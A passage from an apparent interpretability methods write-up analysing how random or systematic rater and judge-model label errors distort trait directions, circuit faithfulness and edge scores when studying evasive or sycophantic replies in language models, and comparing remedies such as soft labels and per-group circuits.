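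When one model is used as a judge to study another, the choice between a five-point scale and a yes-or-no question can change the metric even if the judge's underlying opinion stays the same. It would be easy to test whether the circuit's faithfulness holds in both formats, since the judge could rate the same replies in each.

### What random errors do to a direction

Suppose researchers have equal numbers of evasive and direct replies, and raters assign the wrong label at random to a share e of each. The group labelled "evasive" then contains a share 1 − e of truly evasive replies and a share e of direct ones. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average internal states for truly evasive and truly direct replies, the difference between the labelled groups is

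$$\left[(1-e)\mu^{+} + e\mu^{-}\right] - \left[(1-e)\mu^{-} + e\mu^{+}\right] = (1-2e)(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$$

Wrong labels shorten the trait direction, but on average it still points the same way. If 15% of labels are wrong, it keeps 70% of its length. The random variation between replies doesn't shrink with it, so researchers need about 1/0.7² ≈ 2 times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well. An estimate from 128 examples of each kind would be about as good as one from 63 correctly labelled examples of each kind. If researchers steer by adding the direction, they also have to scale it up to get the same effect.

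Real errors are seldom this random. Raters may mistake short replies for evasive ones, for example. Suppose that the direct replies they mislabel have an average state of μ⁻ + s, and the evasive replies they mislabel have an average of μ⁺ − s. Here s is the change in internal state that goes with being short. The labelled difference becomes

$$(1-2e)(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}) + 4e\,s$$

With e = 0.15, that is 0.7 times the true difference plus 0.6 times s. If s has the same magnitude as the true difference and is at right angles to it, the direction tilts about 41 degrees towards shortness. More examples would make the estimate of this direction more precise but would not remove the tilt. A circuit traced to it would include parts that control length.

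The same formula shows that some errors don't distort the direction. If raters mislabel only borderline replies whose states lie halfway between the two averages, s is half the true difference, and the two terms add up to exactly the true difference. So to judge how far to distrust a direction, researchers need to know what kind of reply the raters got wrong as well as the error rate.

### What a judge's errors do to faithfulness

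Faithfulness is less sensitive to a judge's errors than one might expect. Suppose a judge decides whether each reply is evasive. It wrongly calls a share a of direct replies evasive and a share b of evasive replies direct. If the true share of evasive replies is p, the judge reports

$$p' = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

If a judge's error rates are the same in all three runs, its errors multiply each true share by one constant and add another, which leaves the faithfulness ratio unchanged. For example, suppose the true shares of replies showing the behaviour are 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 74% with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 80%. A judge that gets 15% of both kinds of reply wrong would report 78%, 22% and 66.8%, and faithfulness would still be (66.8 − 22)/(78 − 22) = 80%. The error rates for the two kinds of reply don't have to be equal.

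But the result becomes less certain because the judge's errors shrink the gap between the clean and corrupted runs from 80 points to 56. With 64 independent replies in each run, the standard error of faithfulness rises from about 8 to 13 percentage points. Researchers would need about 2.7 times as many replies to make up for this.

Errors that depend on the intervention are worse, because they don't cancel. Running only the circuit can produce slightly garbled text, and a judge rating courtesy may mark it down for that. Suppose the clean run deserves a rating of 90, the corrupted run 20 and the circuit 76, so that faithfulness is 80%. If the judge takes 10 points off the circuit's replies for clumsy wording, measured faithfulness is (66 − 20)/70 ≈ 66%.

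The same habit would make the circuit look more necessary than it is. If ablating the circuit lowers the deserved rating from 90 to 55, necessity is 35/70 = 50%, but taking off another 10 points for clumsy wording would raise it to 64%. For evasiveness, the bias in faithfulness could go the other way, since garbled text doesn't answer the question and the judge might call it evasive. Rating more replies wouldn't fix these biases. Researchers would have to ask people to rate some replies from each run and check whether the judge's errors differ between runs.

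### When raters consistently mean different things

Half the raters might call a reply sycophantic when it agrees too readily, and the other half when it praises too much. If each group labels a random half of the examples, with equal numbers in each class, and the two groups' trait directions are a and b, the pooled direction is their average, (a + b)/2.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for agreement and praise were nearly unrelated, so suppose that a and b are at right angles and have the same length. The pooled direction then has a cosine similarity of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 to each. More generally, if a and b have a cosine similarity of c, the pooled direction has a similarity of √((1 + c)/2) to each. A circuit traced to the pooled direction would mix agreement and praise.

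The pooled direction is only 71% as long as either group's own. Random errors at a rate of 15% shorten it by almost the same amount, so researchers can't tell from the length whether the groups disagree or the raters made random errors. They can tell by computing the direction separately for each group. With random errors, the two directions would differ only by sampling noise.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better when the differences for individual training examples pointed in much the same direction as their average. Low similarity to the average is therefore a possible warning sign. In the sycophancy case, even a training example with no noise would have a similarity of only 0.71. But low similarity could also have other causes, such as a wide range of topics.

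Pooling can hide edges altogether. For a fixed pair of clean and corrupted runs, the score that EAP or EAP-IG gives an edge is linear in the metric, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If the metric is the average of two groups' ratings, each edge's pooled score is therefore the average of its two scores:

| Edge | Score for group 1 | Score for group 2 | Pooled score |
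|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| B | +0.8 | 0 | +0.4 |
| C | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Edge A is the most important edge for group 2 and ties for first in group 1, but it is missing from the pooled circuit. Edge C ranks first in the pooled circuit even though it isn't the most important edge for either group. Exact patching has the same problem if the text is fixed, because it measures the difference between two values of the metric.

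Opposite edge scores can easily arise when researchers compare stored replies. Suppose one reply changes the subject and the other is "I won't comment". Raters who think evasion means covertly avoiding the question will call the first reply more evasive. Those who think it means withholding information may choose the second, because it provides none. If the metric is the log-probability of the more evasive reply minus that of the other, the two groups' metrics have opposite signs, and so do all their edge scores.

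If the raters disagreed like this about every pair, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs would also average to zero, and the researchers would notice. It's more dangerous if the raters disagree about only some pairs, because the gap then shrinks but doesn't disappear, and the edges that matter only for the disputed pairs drop out of the circuit.

Pooling doesn't always remove edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found a circuit for a mixture of addition and box questions. Of that circuit's edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit. The study mixed tasks, not raters, but the averaging is the same.

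A high pooled faithfulness doesn't guarantee that the circuit works for both groups either. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gaps between the clean and corrupted runs according to each group, and F₁ and F₂ the circuit's faithfulness by each group's ratings. If the groups are equally large, then

$$F_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{g_1F_1 + g_2F_2}{g_1+g_2}$$

Suppose group 1 sees a gap of 60 points between the runs and group 2 sees a gap of 20. A circuit with a faithfulness of 100% for group 1 and 40% for group 2 would have a pooled score of 85%, just enough to pass the usual threshold, because the group that sees the smaller gap has less influence on the result. A majority vote can be even more one-sided, because if two of three raters share a reading, the third rater's reading never affects a disputed label.

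### Keeping only the clear cases

Researchers often drop the examples that raters disagree on. If two raters each make random errors 15% of the time, they agree on 74.5% of the examples, and only 3% of those labels are wrong. A direction built from these examples keeps 94% of the length it would have with no label errors.

If random errors were the only problem, keeping only the examples on which two raters agree would waste ratings. Doing this with 100 examples gives about the same precision as 66 correctly labelled examples. Using the same 200 ratings to label 200 different examples once each gives the precision of 98 correctly labelled ones. This assumes that additional examples are easy to produce, as they usually are when a model writes them.

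Removing the examples that raters disagree on may change which behaviour is being studied. In CLARITY, the obvious way to get clean labels is to compare clear replies with clear non-replies, where agreement is 0.97. But this removes all the ambivalent answers, including every deflection and dodge. The resulting circuit would be for openly declining to answer or admitting ignorance, so calling it an evasiveness circuit would be misleading.

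Circuit studies often select clear cases in other ways. Feldhus and colleagues excluded sentence pairs labelled "neutral", leaving only those where one sentence followed from the other or contradicted it. Chen, Ying and colleagues kept only questions on which the model gave way to the user, and Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts where steering changed whether the model refused. Such filters make the contrast stronger and faithfulness easier to measure. But the results apply to cases where the behaviour is strong, and may not explain mildly evasive or hesitant replies.

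A circuit found on clear cases may still work on less clear ones, and researchers can test whether it does. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits behind the distinction between living and non-living things. It used 500 high-margin examples for the search and tested the circuits on the remaining examples that had passed its filters. Faithfulness reached 85% in all four models. For evasiveness, a harder test would use replies that raters disagreed about and score faithfulness separately for each reading.

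### Comparing the remedies

Before choosing a remedy, researchers should find out why raters disagree. A simple way is to have the same people rate some replies again after a few weeks. If raters often contradict their own earlier ratings, the ratings contain a lot of random error or the replies are hard to judge. If raters mostly give the same ratings as before but still disagree with each other, they probably have different standards.

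| Remedy | When errors are random | When raters have different, stable readings |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Reduce the error | Still mix the readings |
| A circuit for each rater group | Leave less data for each search | Show whether the readings lead to different circuits |
| Resampling the raters | Shows how uncertain the result is | Shows how much the result depends on who took part |
| Agreement ceiling | Shows how well a perfect judge could do | Needs a separate figure for each group |

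Soft labels record the share of raters who chose each label instead of only the majority's choice. A reply that 7 of 10 people call evasive counts as 0.7 evasive, so it has less influence on the direction than a unanimous one. But a 50% share can mean either that everyone was unsure or that two groups were certain of opposite answers. In the sycophancy example, where the two groups' directions were at right angles, soft labels would give exactly the same pooled direction as before.

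Researchers without enough human ratings might ask a model to estimate how people would split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On the texts that divided people most, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers came closer to the human split than ordinary assistant models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking a model directly for the percentage worked better than sampling its own answer several times. A strong reasoning model may therefore be a poor source of soft labels even if it judges the majority's opinion well.

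When rater groups read a behaviour differently, the most direct response is to find a separate circuit for each group. No published study seems to have done this, or to have computed trait directions by rater group. Oesterling and colleagues come closest, but their rules describe how groups of raters judge a reply, not how a model produces it. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) learns a vector for each rater, but these vectors also represent the raters, not the behaviour of the model under study.

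Raters are easy to group by age or nationality, but *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant association between raters' backgrounds and their ratings, as some earlier studies had reported. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree with one another. That is probably a better starting point for finding circuits, because it is based on how people use the label. Some raters will agree by chance, so researchers should form the groups on one set of replies and search for circuits on another.

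Two groups' circuits could also differ just because the search is noisy, which is why repeated searches in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* produced different circuits. A fair comparison would therefore repeat the search within each group and split the raters at random as a control. The most useful test is whether group 1's circuit is faithful when measured against group 2's ratings. If it is, the disagreement about the label may not matter for the mechanism.

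Resampling the raters means repeatedly drawing a new set from the original raters, allowing repeats, and recomputing the circuit for each set. This needn't take much computing if the contrast stays fixed and each rater has a metric with a gradient, such as a model trained to predict that person's ratings. Edge scores are linear in the metric, so researchers can calculate them once for each rater and average them for each new set. The main limitation is the number of raters. Three raters allow only 10 different combinations, including the original one, and can't represent the range of views that 123 people might have.

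An agreement ceiling shows what score would be realistic, and it can be higher than the rate at which two people agree. If each rater makes random errors on 15% of replies, two raters will agree 74.5% of the time, but a perfect judge will agree with either of them 85% of the time. A judge model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other is therefore not necessarily faulty.

A circuit's score should also be compared with a ceiling, the highest score that disagreement between raters allows. Suppose researchers count how often a circuit's reply gets the same label as the full model's reply to the same question. If different people rated the two replies, even identical replies would get matching labels only 74.5% of the time with these raters. A match rate of 70% would be close to the best possible result, whereas with perfect raters it would mean that the circuit behaved differently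 on 30% of the questions. Researchers can measure the ceiling by having two people independently rate the same replies from the full model.
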